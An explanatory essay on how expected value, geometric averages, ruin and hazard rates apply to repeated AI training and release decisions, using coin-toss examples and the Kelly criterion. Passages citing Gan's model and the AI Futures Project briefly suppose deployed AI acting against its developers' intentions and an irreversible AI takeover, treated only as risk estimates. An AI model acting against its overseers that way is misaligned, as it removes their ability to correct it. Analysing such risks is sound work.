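# Outcome variance in repeated AI development and deployment: expected value, geometric averages and long-run survival

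## Repeated gambles, averages and ruin

AI developers train a system, release it, run it for some months, and then do the same with its successor. Outcome variance is the spread in the results. Two training runs from one recipe can produce models of different quality, and one model can pass a task one day and fail it the next. When failures do little harm, a developer can treat the spread as noise and look at the average. A long series is harder to value when some failures would end it, because the value of each later attempt then depends on surviving the earlier ones. Most of the theory was developed for gambles with money, and a coin toss is enough to illustrate it.

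### Rounds, and three kinds of variation

A round is one gamble in the series. In AI it can be a training run, a release, or a fixed period of deployment such as a month. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of dangerous technologies, considers a future made up of risky "experiments", so each new development is a round. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026, uses the month as the round. One of its examples is a rule that each company must incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. For comparison, it cites the American aviation regulator, which allows at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The choice of unit matters because a 1 percent risk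 per month equals a 1 percent risk per release only for a company that releases once a month.

Rounds can differ because training is partly random. The order of the data and some of the starting values depend on a number called the seed, so changing only the seed gives a different model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) tested this at a Greek AI company by training a language model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same test. The spread in scores was larger than any effect they had measured from better data or a different recipe. They suspect the low score reflects an occasional bad run rather than evenly spread noise, though three runs are too few to show how often bad runs happen.

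A single finished system also varies from one use to the next. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports on an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by taking actions) that attempted each of 87 tasks five times. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. With one run per task, some of the other 12 would have counted as successes and some as failures, and nothing would have distinguished them from the tasks with consistent results. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score agents on this consistency in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. For each task they take the share of runs that succeed, p, compute (2p − 1)², and average over the tasks. An agent that always passes half its tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while one that passes each task half the time scores 0, although both have an average success rate of 50%.

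Variation between training runs can compound with variation between uses of the same model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares sets of five models that differ only in their seed and measures how often they comply with harmful requests. The spread is sometimes much wider when text generation is random than when that randomness is switched off and only the differences from training remain. In a robotics experiment, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), one trained controller succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and then, six days later, in 2 of 10. Ten attempts are few, but a single round of testing would have given a poor idea of how reliable the controller was.

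Some uncertainty is about facts that every round shares, such as how hard alignment is, that is, how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Writers at the AI Futures Project say they are highly uncertain about this. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model around a related unknown, the amount of protection that a month of safety research provides. A gambler with a bent coin can expect luck to even out over many tosses, but the bend affects every toss. The survey chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) gives the usual terms for this distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains when someone repeats the same experiment, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more information could reduce. Repetition spreads aleatoric risk over the rounds, but not an epistemic risk that all the rounds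 share, though the early rounds may supply evidence about it.

### One coin and two averages

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) uses a gamble to show how much two reasonable averages can differ. A player starts with $1 and tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6.

The arithmetic mean, or expected value, is the sum of each outcome times its probability. Here it is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05, a gain of 5 percent per round. The geometric mean is the product of the outcomes, each raised to the power of its probability. Here it is 1.5^0.5 × 0.6^0.5 = √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5 percent per round.

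Both numbers are correct, as an example with two tosses shows. The four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times the starting stake. Their mean is 1.1025, which is 1.05 squared, but three of the four are losses, because one head and one tail leave 0.9 of the stake in either order. The gap between the mean and the median grows with more rounds. After 100 rounds, the mean is 1.05^100, or about 131 times the stake, while the median player, with 50 heads and 50 tails, has 0.9^50, or about 0.005 times the stake.

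The mean stays high because of a few very lucky players. More than half of it comes from sequences with at least 71 heads in 100, which occur about once in 62,000 tries and turn the dollar into more than a million dollars. Someone who played a large number of these games in parallel and pooled the proceeds would collect close to the mean per game, but a single player almost certainly will not.

Harwood explains in *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics* why the geometric mean gives the typical growth factor. After N tosses, the player's wealth is 1.5 to the power of the number of heads times 0.6 to the power of the number of tails. The Nth root of her wealth is her average growth factor per round. As N increases, the shares of heads and tails both approach one half, so the root approaches √0.9.

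The geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, and the two are equal only if nothing varies. Variance therefore lowers long-run growth whenever results multiply. A less variable coin, which multiplies wealth by 1.15 or 0.95, also has an arithmetic mean of 1.05, but its geometric mean is about 1.045, and the median player ends 100 rounds with about 83 times her starting wealth. The two coins have the same expected value in every round, so the difference between turning $1 into half a cent and turning it into $83 comes entirely from the spread of outcomes.

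### Adding, multiplying and ergodicity

All of this depends on how one round affects the next. Under multiplicative repetition, each round multiplies what is left. Under additive repetition, each round adds or subtracts an amount that does not depend on earlier rounds, so the same coin would pay 50 cents for heads and take 40 cents for tails, however much money the player had. She must be able to go into debt, or a bad start would force her out. The expected gain is 5 cents a round, and after 100 rounds her mean and median wealth are both $6.

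| Rounds | Multiplicative: mean | Multiplicative: median | Multiplicative: chance of being ahead | Additive: mean and median | Additive: chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.10 | $0.90 | 25% | $1.10 | 75% |
| 10 | $1.63 | $0.59 | 38% | $1.50 | 62% |
| 100 | $131 | $0.005 | 14% | $6.00 | 86% |

Peters and Gell-Mann use ergodicity, a concept from physics, to explain the contrast. A random quantity is ergodic if its average over many parallel players at one moment equals its average over a long stretch of one player's time. In the additive game, the change in wealth per round is ergodic. It averages 5 cents over many players, and one player who keeps tossing will see her own average settle at 5 cents too. In the multiplicative game, the change in dollars is not ergodic, but the change in the logarithm of wealth is. Heads adds 0.405 to the logarithm and tails subtracts 0.511,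 so the average change is −0.053 a round, and e^(−0.053) gives the earlier factor of about 0.949.

Peters and Gell-Mann conclude from this arithmetic that a rational person should maximise growth over time, and that expected wealth is a good guide only when repeated gains and losses add rather than multiply. Defenders of expected value accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusion, which requires a further step.

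Whether the results of repeated AI gambles add or multiply depends on what is being counted. Earnings add if what each release earns depends little on what the last one earned. Research progress looks more like multiplication because AI models now help with AI research. In Gan's model, a better AI model speeds up the work that produces its successor. A developer can choose which gambles to take but has much less control over whether their results add or multiply.

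### Ruin

The 1.5/0.6 coin is a bad one to play repeatedly, but it never reduces a player's wealth to zero. Recovering from a 40 percent loss takes a gain of two thirds, and two heads provide more than that. Even after 100 tails in a row, a player would still hold a positive fraction of her dollar and could in principle win it all back. If a round multiplies wealth by zero, however, no later gain can restore it. Ruin of this sort is an absorbing state, which a player can enter but not leave. Losing everything is therefore more than two and a half times as bad as losing 40 percent, because it also removes any chance of recovery.

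In AI, the equivalent of ruin is an irrecoverable failure, after which the people affected cannot correct the error and try again. An attempt that could fail in this way is called a critical try. Engineers usually run a system, watch it fail and repair it, but this does not work when the failure is irrecoverable, so the AI Futures Project wants assessors to estimate such risks in advance.

If every round carries the same chance of ruin p, and the rounds are independent, the chance of surviving n rounds is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 percent, the chance of survival is 90 percent after 10 rounds, 50 percent after 69, and about 5 percent after 300. Rounds accumulate faster when several companies take the risk at once. Three companies that each run an independent 1 percent risk per month reach 69 rounds in 23 months. Constant risk and independence are both strong assumptions, and a risk that depends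 on a shared unknown, such as the difficulty of alignment, violates independence.

The possibility of ruin widens the gap between the two averages. Suppose the coin now has a 1 percent chance in each round of wiping the player out, with heads and tails dividing the other 99 percent equally. The arithmetic mean falls only from 1.05 to about 1.04, even though ruin will very probably end the game. After 300 rounds, the expected value is more than 100,000 times the starting amount, but the chance that the player has anything left is 5 percent. The geometric mean drops to exactly zero because one of the factors in the product is zero. It would also be zero if the chance of ruin were one in a billion, so it can't be used to tell a grave danger from a negligible one.

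### Hazard rates

Real risks rarely stay constant from one round to the next, and some are continuous, with no natural rounds. The hazard rate, which is the chance of ruin in the next short period given survival so far, can describe both kinds. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of ruin is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe within the year of about 11 percent. A probability of ruin can also be converted back into a hazard. The AI Futures Project gives an illustrative 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover for a full-speed run from AI that can automate all coding to AI that outdoes top human experts. That corresponds to an H of about 1.39, or nearly 0.08 a month if spread evenly over the 18 months the group allows for the run.

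Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the chance of surviving forever is above zero only if cumulative hazard stays finite. A constant hazard, however small, adds up without limit, so ruin is certain eventually. But if the hazard is 1 percent in the first period and halves in each period after that, the total never exceeds 2 percent, and the chance of never meeting ruin is about 98 percent. A long future is therefore possible even if risk today is above zero, as long as that risk falls fast enough.

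It also matters whether the risk is a state hazard, which accrues with time spent in a condition, or a step hazard, which accrues with each advance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The standard example of a state hazard, given in the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, is an asteroid strike, which becomes more likely the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect asteroids. Training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows is a step hazard, because the risk depends on how far the frontier moves and not on how long the move takes.

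*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of the first superintelligence as a step risk, a single spike in danger after which total risk probably stops rising. Gan argues that AI poses both this kind of risk and one that grows with time in use, because a model deployed for longer has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Gan's view seems to fit a series of releases better, since each release stays in service for months.

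In a hypothetical example, a deployed system carries a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and each advance to a stronger system carries a step hazard of 0.05. Two advances within 12 months give a cumulative hazard of 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22, or a 20 percent chance of ruin. If the developer spreads the same two advances over 24 months, the state part doubles, the step part stays the same, and the chance of ruin rises to 29 percent. Delay only adds danger here because nobody uses the extra year to make the systems safer. If safety research can lower the hazard of every later system, as it does in Gan's model, delay can either raise or lower the chance of ruin.

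### Five ways to value the series

Supporters of expected value would choose the option with the highest probability-weighted total over the whole series, including the full loss from ruin. Supporters of the geometric mean think a single actor whose results compound should choose by typical growth, as gamblers do when they size their bets by the Kelly criterion. Those who put survival first would keep the chance of ruin below a limit before comparing gains, since every later gain depends on surviving to receive it. Some economists weigh extinction risk against longer lives and higher incomes, and ask how much risk those benefits would justify. Some people argue for seeking variance when losses are limited or the outlook is already poor, because the best outcomes can then justify a wider spread.

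## The case for expected value under repetition

Defenders of expected value treat a series of gambles as one large gamble whose possible outcomes are whole histories of the series. If two releases go well and the third ends everything, the value of that history is whatever the first two releases produced. The expected value therefore already reflects the loss of every later round, and repetition needs no separate correction. If maximizing expected value seems to lead to terrible choices over a long series, defenders suspect that someone has assigned the wrong values or left out later rounds.

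Defenders of expected value accept that the median player of the 1.5/0.6 coin has half a cent after 100 rounds. They think she should still play if every extra dollar does as much good as the last, because the rare fortunes then outweigh the many losses. If extra dollars matter less to her as she gets richer, she should average utility instead of dollars, where utility measures how much each outcome matters to her. A player whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth would turn this coin down and size her bets by the Kelly criterion. Defenders therefore attribute her caution to what she cares about, whereas Peters and Gell-Mann attribute it to growth over time.

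Expected utility theory allows any utility function that rises with the value of the outcome. Expected value theory requires utility to be proportional to value, so a one in ten chance of saving 100 lives is as good as saving ten for sure. Someone who follows expected value theory is risk-neutral.

### Four axioms and a veil

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms will choose as if she were maximising expected utility. Harwood states them briefly, and in plain words they are:

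- Completeness: given any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 30 percent chance of A to a 30 percent chance of B when the other 70 percent brings the same result in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

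Let A be a large gain, B the status quo and C extinction. Continuity implies that some nonzero chance of C is small enough for a gamble between A and C to be better than B. Someone who ranks gambles by their geometric mean violates this axiom, because any chance of ruin makes that mean zero. Few people live that way, since most cross roads for small benefits at a tiny risk to their lives.

The usual defence of the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that a person makes willingly but that is certain to leave her worse off. Suppose she violates transitivity by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If she holds C, she will pay a cent to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She now has what she began with, minus three cents, and is willing to repeat the trades. Harwood cites Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* for similar exploits against people who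 violate the other axioms.

The money pumps against violations of independence are less decisive, because they rely on the agent changing course partway through. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma 2019) discusses a way to avoid these pumps called resolute choice, in which the agent picks the best overall plan at the outset and carries it out even if a later step has become unattractive. Critics object that this may require the agent to act against their own preferences at that step. In *Replies to Commentators* (2017), the philosopher Lara Buchak, whose theory of risk gives up independence, addresses a related charge involving Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together guarantee a loss.

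The axioms also don't specify a utility function, so they don't require anyone to be risk-neutral about lives. The veil of ignorance provides another argument. In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi asked how rational people would choose a distribution of income if they didn't know what their place in society would be. He showed that, under certain assumptions about rationality, they would maximise society's expected utility.

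Harwood retells a case from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On Expected Utility* (2022). A thousand people are about to die. One option is certain to save one of them, chosen at random, and the other has a 1 percent chance of saving everyone. The first gives each person a 0.1 percent chance of survival and the second gives each a 1 percent chance, so if they cared only about surviving, all of them would vote for the gamble. Repetition strengthens the argument for the gamble. If 1,000 such groups face the choice and the outcomes are independent, the safe option saves 1,000 people in all, while the gamble saves 10,000 on average and has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of saving nobody.

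The argument is harder to apply to gambles with the whole world. Carlsmith's thousand people exist whichever option they choose, but a gamble that might create a second world, or end this one before later generations arrive, affects who will ever exist. Someone behind the veil of ignorance would need to know whether she might be one of the people who never exist, and that question has no obvious answer within the thought experiment.

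### When expected value advises caution

A risk-neutral planner can still be very careful if a lot depends on survival. Let F be the value of the future if nobody gambles, G the extra value that a successful gamble brings, and p the chance that it ends everything. Gambling is worth (1 − p)(F + G) in expectation and abstaining is worth F, so the gamble is worth taking only if

G > pF/(1 − p).

If F is 1,000 years of benefit at today's level, a release with a 1 percent chance of ruin (p) must bring a gain G of more than about 10.1 years of benefit. The threshold falls to about one year at a risk of 0.1 percent and rises to 111 years at 10 percent. Economists have used the same sort of comparison to estimate how much AI risk is acceptable.

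F must also reflect later dangers. Suppose each round that humanity survives is worth 1. If every later round carries a 1 percent chance of ruin, the future is worth only 99, and any gain above 1 justifies a 1 percent risk today. If later rounds carry a 0.1 percent chance, the future is worth 999, and the gain must again exceed about 10.1. The safer a planner expects later rounds to be, the more the future is worth and the fewer risks the planner should take now.

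Maximising expected value one round at a time gives very different results from maximising it over the whole series. Imagine a developer with 300 rounds ahead, each offering a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 1.05 with a 1 percent chance of ruin. In any single round, the risky option has the higher expected value, 1.04 against 1. A developer who considers only the current round will choose it every time and collect about 99 in expectation over the series. A developer who plans over all 300 rounds will play safe for the first 296 rounds, take the risk only in the last four, when there is little left to lose, and collect just over 300 in expectation.

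Planning can also show when to stop. Suppose a world whose future is worth 1,000 may take a gamble as often as it likes. Each attempt has a 1 percent chance of destroying everything, including earlier gains, and otherwise adds 20 to the future's value. Every success puts more at stake, so the threshold pF/(1 − p), the gain needed to justify another attempt, rises. After 49 successes the future is worth 1,980 and the threshold is exactly 20, so another attempt would no longer raise expected value.

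| Rounds before stopping | Value if the world survives | Chance of survival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 49 | 1,980 | 61% | 1,210 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 37% | 1,098 |
| 300 | 7,000 | 5% | 343 |

Stopping after 49 rounds is much better than playing on for 300, but it still accepts a 39 percent chance of ruin. The planner stops only because the gain stays fixed while the stake grows. If each success added 2 percent of the current stake, the gain would always stay above the threshold, so the planner would never stop.

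### Doubling the world or losing it

The economist Tyler Cowen posed an extreme version of this problem to Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Bankman-Fried had agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham, and felt "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then described a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of everything disappearing. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing.

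Bankman-Fried was willing to take the offer, provided the two worlds could not interact. Otherwise, people from the first might eventually have settled the second anyway, and a copy would not double the total value. He also wondered how anyone could know the offer was real, but set that aside for the hypothetical. When Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

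The bet passes the test in the previous section because a second world is worth 1, which exceeds the threshold of 0.96 for F = 1 and p = 49%. It passes again after each success because the stake and the gain double together, so planning ahead leads to the same choices as maximising expected value round by round. After ten rounds the expected value is 1.02^10, or about 1.22 worlds. Any failure leaves nothing, so all of that value comes from the single history of ten successes, which leaves 1,024 worlds and has a probability of 0.51^10, or about 0.12 percent.

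The exchange later came up in Bankman-Fried's court case. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, relayed a social media post reporting that Judge Kaplan had described him as willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on Earth.

Some defenders of expected value would avoid the conclusion by denying that value can keep doubling. If total value has an upper limit, later doublings add less and less, and the player eventually stops. Suppose w worlds have a value of w/(w + K), which approaches 1 as w grows and is one half when w equals K. She will accept the bet only while w is below K/49. With K = 1,000, she would play five rounds, hoping to reach 32 worlds, and would lose everything with a probability of 96.5 percent. She refuses the first bet only if K is 49 or less. So if the limit is high enough to allow for a very large future,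 she will still make a series of bets that is likely to lose the present world.

A limit on value also has a moral drawback, because near the limit an additional world full of happy people adds almost no value. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, finds it overwhelmingly plausible that curing one more person of blindness is equally valuable however many others doctors have cured. Someone who agrees, and who thinks the same about whole lives, will find it hard to accept a limit.

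If the game can go on for ever, there is no best plan. Stopping after n + 1 rounds always has a higher expected value than stopping after n, but never stopping leads to ruin with a probability of 1. Limiting the number of rounds solves this problem, but survival can still be very unlikely. With a limit of ten rounds, the best plan is to play all ten, which leaves a one in 840 chance of survival. Bankman-Fried's own doubts were about infinite cases. He thought the mathematics worked well while all the numbers were finite, and knew of nobody who had come away satisfied from thinking about infinite utility.

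One can also accept the conclusion, as he did. The position is consistent, since a player who has survived six rounds faces the same favourable odds as at the start and has no reason to abandon her plan. But she must let a history with a 1 in 840 chance of occurring outweigh all the others, and over 100 rounds that chance falls to about 1 in 10^29. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) cites the philosopher Russell, who regards people whose choices depend on negligible probabilities of enormous rewards as fanatics. Anyone who finds the bet absurd has a reason to doubt either risk neutrality or the assumption that value is unlimited, neither of which the axioms of expected utility require.

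In practice, the thin margin gives a defender of expected value another reason to refuse the bet. The bet breaks even at a 50 percent chance of success, so overestimating that chance by two points can make a losing bet look like a winning one. Nobody can estimate the chance of ending the world that precisely. This would justify refusing any real offer like Cowen's, but it would be a much weaker reason if the odds were 80:20.

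### Samuelson and the law of large numbers

Long before Cowen's interview, the economist Paul Samuelson put a milder question about repetition to a colleague over lunch. He described a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. By Thoma's account, the colleague refused a single bet but said he would accept a hundred. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson called this kind of reasoning a fallacy of large numbers, even though a hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 0.04 percent chance of an overall loss.

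The argument against the colleague can work backwards from the last bet. Suppose he maximises expected utility and would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the series, from $9,900 below his present wealth to $19,800 above it. After 99 bets he would refuse the hundredth, however the others had gone, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none, so he can't consistently want the series.

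The law of large numbers concerns the average result per bet. Going from one bet to a hundred reduces the standard deviation of that average from $150 to $15, but it raises the standard deviation of the total from $150 to $1,500 and the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson's example of confusing the average with the total is the idea that an insurance company reduces its risk by insuring more ships. A developer who would reject one release as too dangerous makes a similar mistake by approving fifty on the grounds that the results will average out.

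Samuelson's result depends on the colleague refusing the bet at every relevant level of wealth. Someone who would refuse it today but accept it when a few thousand dollars richer may reasonably want the whole series. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual". Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, notes that Ross and others had found expected-utility maximisers who would refuse one gamble but accept many together. So the colleague was not necessarily irrational, but being almost certain to come out ahead was not enough to justify his choice.

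Samuelson also rejected the advice of growth maximisers, who follow John Kelly in choosing the strategy with the highest typical growth rate. Over a long enough period, that strategy will almost certainly finish ahead of any rival with a different growth rate. Eden and colleagues describe papers from 1971 and 1979 in which Samuelson used examples to show that expected-utility maximisers will generally depart from Kelly's advice. A strategy that finishes ahead in almost every history can still have a lower average utility than its rival, because very rare runs of good or bad luck can affect the average enough to change which strategy is better.

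Eden and colleagues show how to calculate which histories matter. For each share of heads and tails, they weigh how fast wealth grows against how quickly that share becomes improbable as the series gets longer. For the 1.5/0.6 coin, this explains why a risk-neutral player's expected value depends on the lucky histories with about 71 percent heads. Each round multiplies wealth in those histories by 1.1545 and their probability by 0.9095. The product is 1.05, the coin's expected growth factor per round.

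A more cautious player, whose utility is −1/w when her wealth is w, has an expected utility that depends mainly on unlucky histories with about 29 percent heads, which are just as rare. Only a player with logarithmic utility, as in the Kelly criterion, bases her choice on the typical history with equal numbers of heads and tails. Samuelson's objection therefore applies as much to fear of rare losses as to hope of rare gains. Over a long horizon, most expected-utility maximisers base their choices on events that almost never happen, and Eden and colleagues take no position on whether they should.

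### Whether the long run leaves room for risk aversion

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory lets someone evaluate whole histories and still give the worse ones extra weight. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds each gain in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(P). Here P is the probability of doing at least that well, and r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(P) = P, the result is ordinary expected utility. Buchak often uses r(P) = P², which reduces the weight of unlikely improvements. The value of a gamble is then the average utility of the worse result from two independent tries.

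This can make sense of Samuelson's colleague even if his utility is proportional to money. One bet is worth −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25 dollars to him, so he refuses it. Two bets together are worth −$12.50, but three are worth about $9.40, and a hundred are worth more than $4,000. The average value per bet rises as the series gets longer because a loss on one bet is more likely to be offset by a win on another.

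Thoma uses this success as the basis for an objection to Buchak's theory. People make small risky choices throughout their lives, such as whether to cycle to work or take an unreliable train. If the train has the same pattern of gains and losses as Samuelson's bet, a commuter who follows Buchak's theory with r(P) = P² will cycle if she plans two journeys at a time but take the train if she plans three. Thoma thinks a rational person should try to choose as she would if she considered all the decisions in her life together. If she also chooses resolutely, she will treat small gambles almost exactly as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would. Buchak's theory then offers no real alternative to expected utility theory in the everyday cases that motivated it.

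A defender of Buchak could let people decide how far ahead to plan, or drop the requirement that they be resolute, meaning that they stick to their plans. Thoma replies that the same attitude to risk would then permit almost any pattern of choices, so the theory could neither guide nor explain people's choices. The usual alternative to resolute choice is sophisticated choice, in which a person predicts what she will want later and plans around it. If Samuelson's colleague chose this way and was offered the bet on a hundred consecutive days, he would reason back from the last day and refuse every time, giving up an almost certain gain.

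Wilkinson supports part of Thoma's argument with theorems but rejects her conclusion. If one option has a strictly higher expected value than another, Buchak's theory will also rank it higher after enough independent repetitions, provided r is continuous. Expected utility theory will do the same for a broad class of risk-averse utility functions. This can also hold for a one-off choice if enough other gambles follow it. But when two options have equal expected values, a risk-averse person may prefer the safer one no matter how often she repeats the choice.

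The number of repetitions needed can also be very large. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1 percent chance of curing 101 people. An expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the square root of the number cured needs more than 2,540 repetitions to prefer the gamble. If her utility is instead the logarithm of one plus the number cured, she needs about 5,060. A follower of Buchak's theory with r(P) = P² needs around 320,000, according to a normal approximation.

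High-stakes choices are the exception that matters most for ruin. However many gambles a person has ahead of her, a single choice can be large enough to outweigh them all. Wilkinson's example is a political leader deciding whether to start a war. Thoma's claim concerns small stakes, and she thinks agreement there is enough to make Buchak's theory redundant. Wilkinson's reply seems stronger, since a moral theory most needs to be right when the stakes are highest. *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* also argues for risk neutrality, but from evidential decision theory, in which people treat their own choices as evidence about the world. Its conclusion covers moral decisions and depends on further empirical assumptions.

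Wilkinson's theorems also concern sums, in which good results in some rounds make up for bad results in others, but no other round can make up for ruin. To someone with r(P) = P², one round of Cowen's bet is worth 2 × 0.51² = 0.52 worlds, which is less than the one she has, so she declines it. Ten rounds are worth about 0.0015 worlds to her, although their expected value is 1.22. Repetition moves her closer to risk neutrality in Samuelson's bet but further from it in Cowen's, so the long-run argument gives her no reason to become risk-neutral about ruin.

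Giving extra weight to bad outcomes favours survival in this case because losing the world is the worst possible outcome. If humanity's survival could lead to something worse than extinction, the same weighting could count against survival. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) examines and disputes an argument of this kind, in which deferring to future people's likely aversion to risk makes preventing extinction less valuable.

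## The case for the geometric mean

A player who cares about typical growth need not refuse every volatile gamble, because she can often stake only part of her wealth. The 1.5/0.6 coin shrinks a typical player's wealth by about 5 percent a round if she stakes all of it. If she stakes only a quarter each round, heads multiplies her total wealth by 1.125 and tails by 0.9. The geometric mean is then √(1.125 × 0.9), or about 1.006, so her wealth typically grows by about 0.6 percent a round.

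### How much to stake

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a rule for choosing the stake in 1956. The simplest case is an even-money bet, in which a winner gains the amount staked and a loser forfeits it. Suppose the player wins with probability p and stakes the same fraction f of her wealth every round. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by

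g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

At the best stake, a small change in f makes no difference to growth, so the slope of g is zero:

p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f) = 0.

Rearranging gives p(1 − f) = (1 − p)(1 + f), so f = 2p − 1. This is a maximum because the slope falls as f rises. A player with a 50 percent or lower chance of winning should stake nothing, and only a player certain to win should stake everything.

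With a 75 percent chance of winning, the Kelly stake is half of her wealth. The table shows what happens to someone who starts with $1,000 and plays 20 rounds at various stakes.

| Share staked | Mean growth per round | Typical growth per round | Mean wealth after 20 rounds | Median wealth after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 4.6% | $2,650 | $2,470 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 10.0% | $10,500 | $6,740 |
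| 50% | 25% | 14.0% | $86,700 | $13,700 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 7.6% | $584,000 | $4,320 |
| about 84% | 42% | none | $1.1 million | about $1,000 |
| 100% | 50% | ruin | $3.3 million | $0 |

Mean wealth rises with the stake up to 100 percent, so a risk-neutral player bets everything. Typical growth peaks at a stake of 50 percent and falls to zero at about 84 percent. A player who bets everything each round has about a 0.3 percent chance of still having money after 20 rounds.

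The method also works for other odds. Harwood considers a fair coin that pays ten times the stake on heads. The Kelly stake is only 45 percent of the player's wealth, and a player who stakes everything has an even chance of being broke after one toss.

Staking too much does more harm than staking too little. In the table, a stake 25 points below the best one gives 10 percent growth, while a stake 25 points above it gives 7.6 percent. The difference matters most when the player has misjudged the odds. If she thinks she has a 75 percent chance of winning and stakes half her money, but her real chance is 60 percent, she typically loses about 3 percent a round on a bet that favours her. With the right stake, 20 percent, she would gain 2 percent. For this reason, many gamblers bet less than Kelly's formula recommends.

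### What variance costs

For small gains and losses, a simple formula shows how much variance costs:

typical growth ≈ mean − half the variance.

The formula for average log growth per round, the mean minus half the variance, comes from approximating ln(1 + x) by x − x²/2, where x is the proportional gain or loss in one round. For the 1.5/0.6 coin, the mean is 0.05 and the variance is 0.2025, so the formula gives about −0.051, close to the exact figure of −0.053.

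The formula becomes less accurate as the stakes rise. For a bet of half one's wealth on the 75 percent coin, it gives a growth in log wealth of 0.156, when the true figure is 0.131. For a bet of everything it gives 0.125, although a player who keeps making that bet is certain to be ruined eventually. The mean and variance don't show whether the worst result is a setback or ruin, so anyone who valued a series of AI releases only by them would miss the main danger.

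### Why growth maximisers finish ahead

The mathematician Leo Breiman proved in 1961 that Kelly's strategy has a strong long-run advantage. According to Harwood's summary of this research, the ratio of a Kelly bettor's wealth to that of someone whose strategy differs from Kelly's in more than trivial ways tends to infinity as the bets continue. Kelly bettors also reach distant wealth targets sooner, and the advantage persists if the odds change from one round to the next.

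A contest between two players of the 75 percent coin shows why. The Kelly bettor stakes half her wealth each round, and the bolder player stakes three quarters. The bolder player gains on her with each win but falls back much further with each loss. The Kelly bettor is ahead whenever losses make up more than about 18 percent of the rounds, and on average they make up 25 percent. Luck can keep the share of losses unusually low for a while, but not indefinitely, so her probability of being ahead rises from 77 percent after 20 rounds to 94 percent after 100.

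Breiman showed that a player who maximizes the geometric mean return will almost certainly end up richer than a bolder player. This doesn't answer Samuelson's objection that the bolder player's rare wins may be valuable enough to justify her choice. The advantage also takes time to appear, and it requires that the players can always keep playing.

### From a betting rule to a norm

Kelly's formula is useful to someone who already wants her wealth to grow in the long run, but a general rule for rational choice needs a reason why she should want that. Peters and Gell-Mann offer one. They think an average over many parallel players matters to a person only if she belongs to a large group that shares its winnings, or if the quantity is ergodic, which means the average also describes what will happen to her over time. Neither is true of a lone gambler whose results multiply.

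In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people value money by its logarithm, because an extra coin means less to the rich than to the poor. Peters and Gell-Mann get the same logarithm without any psychology, because it turns multiplication into a steady rate of growth. On their account, two people who feel very differently about money should make the same choices if they face the same gambles in the same circumstances.

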